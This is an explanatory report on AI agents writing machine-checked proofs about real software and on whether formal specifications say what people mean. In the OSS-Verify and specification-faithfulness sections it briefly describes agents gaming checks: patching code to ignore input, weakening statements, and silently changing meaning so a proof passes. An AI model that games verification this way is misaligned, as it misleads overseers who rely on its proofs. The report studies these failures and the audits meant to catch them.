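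behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

The specification describes the effect of each kernel call but leaves many details open. For example, it lets the kernel run any thread that is ready, while the C code picks a particular one from its queues. If the C code could pick a thread that was still waiting for a message, the theorem would be false. The proof also shows that the code never performs an operation that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array. It assumes that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code work correctly.

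This is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes. A kernel that let every program access all of memory might never crash, but it would violate the specification.

Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. Writing the kernel had taken only about two person-years, so the proof took about ten times as much work as the program.

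The C compiler CompCert took less work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, it required about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler itself. Few people can write such proofs. Kleppmann guesses a few hundred worldwide, though he calls this a wild guess.

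### From fuzz harness to theorem

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, OSS-Verify, in detail.

Its main idea is to use the fuzz harnesses that the projects already have as specifications. A harness for a compression library might look like this:

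```
harness(input):
    packed := compress(input)
    result := decompress(packed)
    assert result = input
```

A fuzzer would only try this program on many inputs, but OSS-Verify requires a proof that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. In this example, the proof would also show that compressing and then decompressing a file always restores it, because the program stops with an error if the check in its last line fails.

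The procedure starts by compiling the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a fairly simple processor instruction set. C and C++ programs often keep running after an invalid memory access, so the compiler adds checks that stop the program when one occurs. Proving that the program never crashes then also rules out the memory errors these checks detect.

A tool then generates the entire theorem from the compiled program and formal descriptions of the processor and of a Linux process. The theorem states that the program ends normally, without a memory error or failed assertion, for every permitted input, every response the modelled operating system can give and every arrangement of memory. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

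Sometimes the theorem is false because the library has a bug. The agent then patches the library, the tool compiles the new version and generates a new theorem, and the agent tries to prove that one. The agent could cheat by making the program ignore its input, which would make it easy to prove safe. The developers therefore penalised patches, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

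The agent completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzing is unlikely to find these because fuzzers mostly run small inputs, which they can try much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

The result is still narrower than "verified library" suggests. Each proof covers only the calls that one harness makes, which may be a small part of how other programs use the library. The programs are single-threaded. Where the agent changed the code, the proof applies to the changed version, so users benefit only if they run that version.

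They probably also run it on a different processor. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that OSS-Verify links its programs with musl, a small version of the standard C library. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, which is larger and more optimised. Even the simple routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, but 316 in the version that glibc selected on Leip's x86 machine.

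Leip and colleagues at two security companies started building a formal model of x86 programs in mid-September 2026. By the end of October they had proved a security property for full runs of a program that uses glibc. The theorem assumes one specific processor model, among other conditions, and allows the program to crash before it reaches its main function. The result is early, but six weeks is a short time to build the model and complete such a proof.

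### Signal's encryption

Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages all use the encryption protocol from Signal, a messaging app. A proof about the protocol's design cannot detect a mistake in the program that implements it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November, reports proofs about the compiled machine code of libsignal, Signal's own implementation. These proofs establish more than the absence of crashes.

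They checked a small command-line program linked with libsignal and compiled for the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the program sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The session starts with a handshake in which the two devices agree on secret keys. Then a procedure called the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth.

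The proofs cover confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read the messages, and authenticity, which means that they cannot forge them. They also cover forward secrecy, which protects earlier messages if an attacker steals the current keys, and post-compromise security, which protects later messages once the devices have exchanged new keys that the attacker does not have.

DeepMind's researchers proved these properties in two ways, which make different assumptions about the cryptography. Symbolic proofs assume perfect cryptography, meaning that an attacker can copy, swap or resend encrypted messages but learns nothing from one without its key. These proofs can show whether a program ever reveals a key or accepts a message from the wrong person, but they cannot detect a weakness in the cipher itself.

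Computational proofs treat the attacker as an algorithm with limited computing power and show that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its basic components, such as the cipher. They do not assume perfect cryptography, but they do depend on explicit assumptions about how hard those components are to break. The computational proofs cover all four properties above, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret even from an attacker who later has a quantum computer.

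People were most involved in stating what to prove. Several models helped translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Gemini agents then wrote the proofs without human guidance, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. Afterwards the agents audited the result and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

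Reports of the proof's length conflict. The one-line description of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), mentions "over three million lines". The security expert Bruce Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) quotes the body of the same announcement, which gives over six million. The technical paper gives about 6.5 million, which is the figure to use because it agrees with the body of the announcement. The lower number may be left over from an earlier draft.

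All those lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which the proof takes as given. There are 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, so reviewers have much less to check. But 26,000 lines is three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in any of them could make the theorem weaker than it seems. If the 1% marked for review refers to the whole Lean development, reviewers would have roughly another 65,000 lines to check.

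The researchers tested the method by restoring two long-fixed bugs in copies of the program. For each bug, they obtained a machine-checked proof that the faulty program violates one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is better evidence than an agent's failure to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agent missed a step. The results show that the specifications are strong enough to exclude two real mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that the specifications would exclude unknown ones. The test did not cover the computational theorems.

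The proofs found no new vulnerabilities in the code they covered. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, they leave out group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through things like how long an operation takes). If a phone generated predictable keys, for example, an attacker could read its messages even though the verified code handled those keys correctly.

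### Code that ships in products

Microsoft, Apple and a group working on a decompression library have verified source code instead of compiled programs. This makes the proofs easier to relate to what programmers write, but a compiler error could still introduce a fault.

SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company verifies new algorithms in it. Software engineers write the code in Rust, without changing their style to suit the proof. Agents help translate the official standard into a Lean specification and write most of the proofs, while people review the specification and the main theorems.

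The specification follows the standard line by line where possible, so a cryptographer can compare the two. It is also a working program, which the team runs on the official test cases to catch copying errors. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. A Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a mathematical function that takes one array and returns another, which is much easier to reason about.

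One of these functions transforms a polynomial with 256 coefficients into a form in which multiplication is faster. The standard describes the calculation with three nested loops. The Rust version has separate code for different processors, some of which uses instructions that handle several numbers at once. According to the theorem, if the input array represents a valid polynomial, the Rust function returns an array that represents the standard's result. The proof assumes that the models of these instructions are correct, and people review the models.

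The first release covers ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers, and SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data. Preview versions of Windows already use this code. The proofs for this code show that its functions return the right answers, which OSS-Verify's proofs do not show.

Apple has published proofs for its implementations of ML-KEM and the signature method ML-DSA in corecrypto, the cryptographic library on its devices. Luca Reinhardt reports that Apple's engineers wrote the code, that its security engineering team published the proofs, which have 50,000 steps, and that about 2.5 billion active devices use the library. Both algorithms, like those in SymCrypt, have exact public standards. Cryptography is a favourable case for verification because such standards already define much of what the code should do.

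The decompression library liblzma is part of xz-utils, a set of tools for compressed files, and its C code was written long before anyone tried to verify it. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents prove that parts of its decoder are free of memory errors and that any result they return agrees with a mathematical model. People wrote the models and specifications.

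An agent could edit only the proof file it was working on, and could not change a definition or a theorem. If it concluded that a theorem was unprovable as stated, it had to explain why and propose an exact correction, which a person then accepted or rejected. This happened with a condition linking the decoder's current phase to the phase that should follow it.

The agents proved at least 22 functions. They also found places where the code adds zero to a null pointer, or subtracts one null pointer from another, which the C standard leaves undefined. These are minor faults compared with a buffer overflow, but a compiler may optimize the code as if such operations never happen.

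The theorems do not show that the decoder always finishes, or that the separately written specifications for its functions fit together. The team had to rewrite the control flow of the largest function because the verification tool did not support the original form. A proof of this kind would not have stopped the 2024 xz-utils backdoor, which an attacker inserted through the process for building and releasing the software.

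A looser method is to verify a copy of the program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite functions from the standard Python interpreter in Lean, line by line. Each copy had to match the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent proved anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions, about 16% of the interpreter, have passed.

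The proofs hold for the Lean copies, and only tests and reviews check that the copies match the real code. The work has still produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Finding bugs requires less certainty than ruling them out, because someone can confirm each bug by running the program.

### The price of a proof

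The saving is clearest in human labour. The work on Signal took four weeks, and the paper has nine authors. Even if all nine worked full-time, that is 36 person-weeks, well under one person-year. seL4 took 20 person-years. The comparison is unfair to the seL4 team, which had to build much of its own proof machinery and proved a complete description of a kernel's behaviour, while DeepMind's team could build on 17 more years of progress in proof assistants. But these advantages alone can't explain a difference of more than twentyfold.

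Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the memory-safety rules of Move, a language for financial contracts. The work took 27 working days with Claude's help, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without it. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, such as how to reason about function calls, which took two days to work out.

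Proofs have meanwhile become much longer:

| Project | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 200,000 | 23 per line of C |
| Largest liblzma function | 183,268 | 542 per line of C |
| OSS-Verify | 180 million | about 750,000 per harness |
| Signal | 6.5 million | 6.5 million for one program |

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total for OSS-Verify. Lim and colleagues report that these proofs are typically about 600,000 lines long, so a few very long ones probably raise the average.

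These proofs are long partly because a single line of C can become many machine instructions, and a proof about compiled code has to account for all of them. The liblzma function has 338 lines in the rewritten form that the team verified, but 1,934 after the compiler's preprocessor fills in its abbreviations. The proof has 95 lines for each line of C in the expanded version. Agents also have less reason to keep proofs short, because nobody needs to read them.

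A long proof is as trustworthy as a short one if the kernel has checked it, but checking it takes more computing time. Some of the liblzma files took hours to check and used up to 20 gigabytes of memory. Rechecking a whole file after each small edit was too slow, so the team built tools that kept the part already checked in memory and rechecked only what came after a change. The team also split large proofs into pieces that separate agents could work on. After the proofs were complete, agents revised the files to make them faster to check, and most improved by at least 30%.

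Finding the proofs took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days on a machine with 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. In a typical session, an agent added a few hundred proof steps before it filled its working memory, and agents continued large proofs from one session to the next using written notes. This is a lot of work for a few parts of one decoder, although agents rather than researchers did much of it.

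The best dollar figure comes from smaller programs. Serbanuta and colleagues obtained proofs for competition problems at about $1.35 per theorem. Their example has about 150 lines, while a typical OSS-Verify proof is 4,000 times as long, so a real library must cost far more. Lim and colleagues list the cost of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, among the things the method still has to reduce.

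As Leip explains, the proof checker and a model of the processor and the operating system can be reused for every later program. Each new program still needs a theorem that people have to understand, a proof that agents have to write, and computing time to find and check that proof.

### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. Critical software may stay in use for decades, and each correction or new feature can invalidate part of the proof, so repairing the proof may eventually take more work than writing it did.

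How much of a proof must change after a code fix depends on whether the proof is about source code or compiled code. Suppose a programmer fixes the binary search bug by replacing (low + high) / 2 with low + (high − low) / 2. In a proof about source code, the step about the midpoint has to change, but proofs about programs that call the function can stay as they are because its precondition and postcondition are the same. In compiled code, the new expression may need an additional instruction, which can move everything after it to a different address. A proof that refers to those addresses then needs changes throughout, even where the program's behaviour is the same.

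After a change, OSS-Verify generates a new theorem for the new program and has the agent prove it. Even raising the input limit above 64 megabytes requires a new theorem and proof. A new compiler version could too, because it may produce different instructions from the same source code. Lim and colleagues mention reusing proofs across shared components as a possible extension, without which a library used in ten programs may need ten proofs.

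Microsoft's approach is better suited to code that changes often. When an engineer edits the Rust code, the tools translate it again and replay the existing proofs, and only those that fail need attention. A failure means either that the proof needs an update or that the edit introduced a real error, and an agent can try to repair the proof before a person investigates. A web page for each function shows engineers what Microsoft has proved and under which conditions, so they can notice if a theorem no longer matches their intention.

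However, replaying a proof script can fail for trivial reasons. In the liblzma project, adding one condition to a loop invariant could make the proof tool rearrange the others, which would break a script written for the old arrangement. When people approved a change to a specification, an agent applied it to a separate copy of the project, rebuilt everything and assigned other agents to repair the broken proofs. A one-line change to the specification might require rechecking thousands of lines of proof.

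A maintainer who accepts a proof of this size will therefore continue to depend on agents. A volunteer who can correct 20 lines of a library in an evening can't realistically repair 600,000 lines of Rocq by hand. If the agent becomes unavailable or too expensive, the old proof remains valid for the old version of the software but doesn't cover later ones.

### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025 Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most software, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proving their absence, partly because users bear much of the damage. If models write the proofs, verification costs less and becomes worthwhile for many more programs.

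He also expected demand to rise, because people would not want to review large amounts of machine-written code. They could ask the model to prove its code correct and rely on the proof checker to reject invalid proofs. The main difficulty would then be writing the specification, followed by changing the habits of the industry.

The first part of this has held up well over the past year. When he wrote, a specialist still had to guide the proofs. DeepMind's agents have since proved the Signal theorems on their own, after people had approved the specifications, and OSS-Verify produced 239 proofs in a field where one large proof used to take years. The amount of computing required is less certain, and the liblzma project shows that old C code can still take months.

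The prediction about mainstream use is further from coming true. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification has remained rare: missing tools, high cost, and the risk that nobody adopts the verified code. Of these, agents have mainly reduced the cost. Tools are still a problem for older languages such as COBOL, which may lack a precise mathematical definition, and can be a problem even for C. Shlyakhtun and colleagues chose liblzma after rejecting several other programs, including the database SQLite, because they were too large or used features the verification tool did not support.

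Apple and Microsoft can put verified code into their own products, but Anthropic's and DeepMind's proofs concern software that other organisations maintain. Those organisations have to decide whether to accept the patches and keep the proofs up to date. Most of the recent work has come from companies with unusual access to models, computers and verification experts.

Kleppmann's case for skipping human review has been tested the least. The agents that worked on SymCrypt, Signal and liblzma proved things about programs that people had written, and in OSS-Verify agents wrote only the patches, which people could audit. The methods would work equally well on machine-written code, since the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote the program. An agent could even choose a simpler design that is easier to verify, which the agents working on liblzma could not do. But a programmer who asks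 for a new application usually has no public standard or existing fuzz harness from which to get the theorem to be proved.

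## How do we know the specification says what was meant?

A proof checker compares a program with its formal specification, so it cannot establish whether the specification says what was meant. People have to judge that, with help from automatic checks that catch many mistakes but cannot rule them out. The latest models faithfully translate most textbook mathematics into formal statements. Results for program specifications are worse, though most of them come from older models.

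### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A valid proof doesn't show that code does what was meant if the specification is too weak. One method in a public benchmark calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) replaced the method's whole body with an instruction to return 0. Dafny verified it, even though the right answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462.

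A proof is also worthless if nothing can meet its assumptions. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave a deliberately wrong piece of reasoning to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. It said that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reproduce Kimina's translation:

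```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean can prove the false conclusion. When Kimina translated the correct version, with 45, it made x a real number. The equivalent mistake in a program's specification is a precondition that no input meets, which lets a verifier accept any code.

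Less extreme mistakes are more common. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate four of them with a version of binary search that must return the leftmost position of the key, or −1 if the key is absent:

| Mistake | Example | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each element must be larger than the one before | The proof does not cover arrays with repeated values |
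| Precondition too loose | The array may be unsorted | A correct binary search fails |
| Postcondition too strict | The result may never be −1 | A correct binary search fails |
| Postcondition too loose | Any position of the key will do | A program that returns a later match passes |

Two of the mistakes make a correct program fail, which wastes time, but somebody will notice them. The other two let a proof succeed, so nobody has a reason to look for the gap they leave.

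### A proof about a single read

A statement can also be true and still cover too few uses of the code. This is the main objection that Lim and colleagues make to OSS-Verify, whose proofs each cover only the calls in one fuzz harness. They illustrate it with a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function works like this:

```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos >= h.cap:  return 0
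    if len > h.cap:  len := h.cap       # should be h.cap - h.pos
    copy len bytes, starting at h.pos, into buffer
    h.pos := h.pos + len
    return len
```

Here h.cap is the total size of the data and h.pos is the position the reader has reached. The function should limit each request to the number of bytes left, but it uses the total size instead.

The library's fuzz harness opens the data, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes it. At the first read the position is 0, so the total size and the number of bytes left are the same. The function copies 64 bytes or all the data, whichever is less, and never goes past the end. A proof that this harness does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes is therefore valid.

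Now suppose a program reads 64 bytes of data in two requests of 40 bytes each:

| Read | Position before | Bytes left | Bytes requested | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 40 | 0 to 39 |
| Second | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 to 79 |

The data ends at byte 63, so the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The faulty limit allows the full 40-byte request because 40 is less than 64, whereas the correct limit would have cut it to the 24 bytes remaining. Reading data in pieces is normal, and the extra 16 bytes could contain something secret.

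Lim and colleagues propose a harness that can make any legal sequence of calls. It treats its input as a list of instructions:

```
while input remains:
    take an operation and a number from the input
    open:   close any open data, then open the next piece of input
    read:   if data is open, read some of it into the buffer
    close:  if data is open, close it
```

One input makes the harness open 64 bytes and read 40 bytes twice, so the theorem that the harness never crashes is false until somebody fixes the bug. The harness skips illegal calls, such as a read after a close, because a crash there would be the caller's fault.

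Agents built harnesses of this kind for 29 of the OSS-Verify libraries. One agent read each library's code and documentation to work out the rules for using it. Another expressed the rules about the order of calls in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no read before the first open", and a third wrote the harness. On average, the original fuzz harnesses used 22.1% of a library's functions, and the new ones used 89.3%. For cJSON, a library that reads JSON data, the share rose from 6.5% to 100%. These figures measure how many functions a harness uses, not how many call orders or arguments it allows.

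Even the published example leaves out some legal uses. It takes the size of each piece of data from a single byte, so no piece is longer than 255 bytes, and it never requests the full 64 bytes the buffer can hold. It would miss a bug that appears only with megabytes of data, while a proof about the narrower fuzz harness could rule that bug out. The example is meant to be simple, but it shows that a harness written to cover everything needs checking too.

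The broader theorem is also much harder to prove. With one fixed sequence of calls, a prover can follow the program from start to finish. The new harness contains a loop that can run any number of times, and each call starts from the state that earlier calls left behind. The prover needs a loop invariant that holds after every legal sequence, and a proof that each function preserves it. In the example, the invariant is

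h.pos ≤ h.cap

The faulty function breaks the invariant, because the second read leaves the position at 80 when the total size is 64. In a real library, the invariant may have to describe linked blocks of memory and which part of the program may use each one, all in terms of machine code. Lim and colleagues have published their harnesses as challenges and have not proved them, but they found new bugs by using the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing.

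They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. That fairly describes OSS-Verify, where agents completed every published proof but the statements were narrow. Better statements may make the proofs difficult again.

### How faithfully models state what people mean

Agents can deliberately weaken a statement so that a proof succeeds, but they also make many unintentional mistakes. Cornish and colleagues measured one kind. They took 12,784 reasoning steps that people had marked as correct in mathematical solutions, and had a language model insert an error into a copy of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proves the translation of a wrong step, the system must have changed the step's meaning, as Kimina did. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction.

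All four models specially trained for translation did this often. Goedel, which was the best at translating correct steps, also did it most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce Lean that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less often. The test can show that a translation is wrong but not that it is right, because a system that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

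Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 227 whole statements from university mathematics textbooks. The agent could search Lean's library and use Lean's error messages to revise its work. Lean accepted 87.2% of its statements as well formed, but only 57.7% of the 227 both compiled and received at least nine out of ten for faithfulness from each of two model judges. Human reviewers read all 67 statements that compiled but failed with the judges, and found 54 unfaithful. An earlier version of the study, which Tolmach and Klaus cite, gave 89.5% for compilation and 60.5% for compilation and faithfulness together.

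Much of this gap came from the error messages. Across the agent's configurations, access to them raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but raised the share that were also faithful by only 27. An agent that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it can lose the original meaning.

Newer models have mostly closed the gap. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had one attempt per statement and no tools. It had accepted 21% of its own single attempts. Two further reviews by models found only four translation errors among the 54 rejected statements and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 did one of those reviews, so it was partly assessing its own work. Nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both newer models may have seen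 the textbooks in training. Still, these problems are not enough to explain such a large improvement.

Specifying a program is a different task, because the description often omits unusual cases. Agarwal and colleagues had six models write Verus preconditions and postconditions for 581 programming-competition problems. They turned each specification into a runnable check and tested it on official examples and on "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. For the three open-weight models, the figures were between 21% and 26%.

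Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and found that it could write a correct Python program for 153 of them, so misunderstanding the problem was not the main cause of these failures. The model was also unreliable at judging its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that had compiled but failed the tests.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate but is less informative about specifications. Six models wrote Rocq specifications for 164 short programming problems, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.05%. To succeed, a specification had to accept every correct example and reject the wrong ones, and a model had to prove each acceptance in Rocq. The same proving model could do this for only 30.49% of the specifications written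 by human experts. Most good specifications would therefore have failed too, and the score mainly reflects how well models could write Rocq and its proofs at the end of 2025.

An agent may also copy a mistake from the code into the specification if it writes the code first. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a problem description and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. For the 903 incorrect programs, each model wrote a specification that matched the description and exposed the error in only about a quarter of cases.

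With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 of the wrong programs passed verification. In 27 of those, the specification followed the program's wrong behaviour, and in the other six it was too weak to exclude it. Only 126 of the 500 correct programs passed, so about one in five passing programs was wrong. That proportion would be lower in a project with fewer wrong programs. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, which probably made the results worse.

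The best recent result is encouraging, but its sample is small. *SpecGuard* (2026) examines models' formal proofs that a programming task conflicts with its own tests. An expert experienced in Lean audited 15 successful proofs from each of four models and judged all 15 of Claude Fable 5's faithful to the task. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free testing, 15 successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. The sample also excluded tasks for which the model failed to produce a proof.

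### Checks and what they miss

The simplest check is to test the specification as one would test a program, with examples of correct behaviour that it should accept and wrong behaviour that it should reject. The examples of wrong behaviour are easy to forget, but without them GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58% in Agarwal and colleagues' tests.

Mutation testing works on specifications too. If a deliberately changed program still verifies, its specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied this method to 794 real Dafny programs. Amaral examined some of the changed programs that still verified and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code in that sample.

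Because some changes have no effect, Silva and colleagues also run both versions. If both verify but return different results for the same valid input, the specification certainly allows more than one answer. They can also prove the opposite. Write Q(x, y) for "the postcondition accepts result y for input x". The specification allows at most one result if, for every valid x,

Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) together imply y₁ = y₂

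Dafny can often prove this automatically. Silva and colleagues applied the two techniques, with some additional manual work, to 3,910 methods from two public benchmarks and found that 3,323 had specifications that allowed several results. Among single-method files in the larger benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled "strong" allowed several results.

Verified systems have had weak specifications too. Silva and colleagues describe earlier research on IronFleet, a distributed system with proofs in Dafny. IronFleet's specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did. When the researchers removed the code that discards duplicate requests, the system still verified.

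However, a specification is sometimes right to allow several results. The first specification of binary search accepts any position where the key occurs, which is enough for many uses. A specification that allows only one result can also require the wrong one. For example, the ladder method's postcondition would have passed the test for strength if it had been "the result is 0".

Vacuity checks look for statements that are only trivially true. For example, a model checker may confirm that every request eventually gets a reply when the model never produces a request, so the result doesn't show that the system would reply to one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2001 and finding an efficient way to detect it, and notes that commercial model checkers now routinely include such a check.

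For proofs about programs, one can add the claim "false" at the end and run the verifier again. If the verifier proves this claim, the assumptions contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses a similar method in Lean. It replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the old proof still works. Either method would expose the impossible assumption in Kimina's theorem if the proof relied on it. But a verifier may fail to prove "false" because the contradiction is hard to find, so passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it.

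Translating a formal statement back into plain language helps people and models notice a changed meaning. In Mei and Douglas's version, one model reads the Lean statement without its comments and describes it in English, and a second model compares the description with the original. This can still miss a contradiction, because a faithful description of contradictory assumptions may sound reasonable. That happened with a formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. The models judged the translation faithful, but a review of the proof found that two of its assumptions could not both be true.

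Mei and Douglas combine these checks with direct judgement by a model and, where possible, a numerical check that calculates both sides of an equation at sample points. They compared the combination with GPT-5.5 as the only judge:

| Statements | Wrong among those accepted: GPT-5.5 alone | Combined checks | Correct ones flagged: GPT-5.5 alone | Combined checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
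| University mathematics | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combination missed fewer errors on every set but also flagged many more correct statements, which somebody has to review. For critical software, the extra review is usually worthwhile. The numerical check has no direct equivalent for many program properties, so the combination may help less with those.

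Experts remain the final check on all of this, and their work takes a lot of time. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for 164 small problems. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) reports that four experts spent about eight person-months labelling where formal statements matched their originals, including finding the definitions a reader needs to judge the match.

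Experts also disagree about whether a translation is faithful. Three reviewers scored the agent's formal statements for Zhang and colleagues. One original statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The agent translated this almost literally. But Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated assumptions and does not contain the identity. The reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of ten.

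### Is a specification easier to review than code?

A reviewer can often check that a specification says what was meant when it is much shorter than the code and there is something independent to compare it with. Yang and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. The specification requires that the output contain the same elements as the input, that the elements at those positions be in order, and that all other elements stay where they were. A reviewer can compare these requirements with the request without knowing anything about sorting algorithms. The specification stays the same if an agent rewrites the function to make it faster, so nobody has to repeat the review.

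The saving grows with the size of the program and its proof, as with Signal. Lim and colleagues say that their harnesses were short enough for a light inspection, and that none needed rewriting.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) makes a practical case for this division of labour. Philipp supervised agents that wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a language designed for verification, and wrote none of the code or proofs himself. The verifier proved 49,280 conditions. He estimates that one cryptographic component took him about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer working by hand. He argues that the main job left for a person is to compare the specification with the published standard.

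The same project provides the best evidence on the other side. One component had to pack a message into a list of numbers, and the agent's code always put two bits in each, which is correct only for the smallest version of the algorithm. All the proofs succeeded, and so did the official tests for the smallest version. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Another error was in SSH, a protocol for secure connections to other computers. The standard derives each encryption key by joining four pieces of data and computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of the result:

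HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

The agent swapped H and X. Every proof still succeeded because the specification did not cover the order of the pieces. The opening exchange with another computer also worked because it did not depend on these keys. The error appeared when the agent's program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation.

A reviewer reading the code could have compared that line with the standard and seen that two items were in the wrong order, but one reading only the specification would have had to notice that a requirement was missing. Missing requirements have caused serious accidents even when the software met its specification, and a formal notation does not make them easier to see.

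Some specifications are also too large to review. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two of the most important security libraries in their set, because each has more than 2,000 functions that other programs can call. They thought a harness for so many functions would be too long to review properly, and that nobody should trust an unreviewed harness.

Deciding what to specify can be difficult even for a small component. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. Before anyone can prove that it works, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which steps another thread may interrupt. A code reviewer has to answer the same questions, but can often run the program to see what it currently does.

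The answer depends mostly on whether the intention is already written down. For a cipher or a file format, comparing a short specification with the published standard is easier than checking optimised code. For a new application, people may discover what they want only by using it, and reviewing a formal specification first could take as much thought as reviewing the program.

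## Can machine-written concurrent and distributed code be verified?

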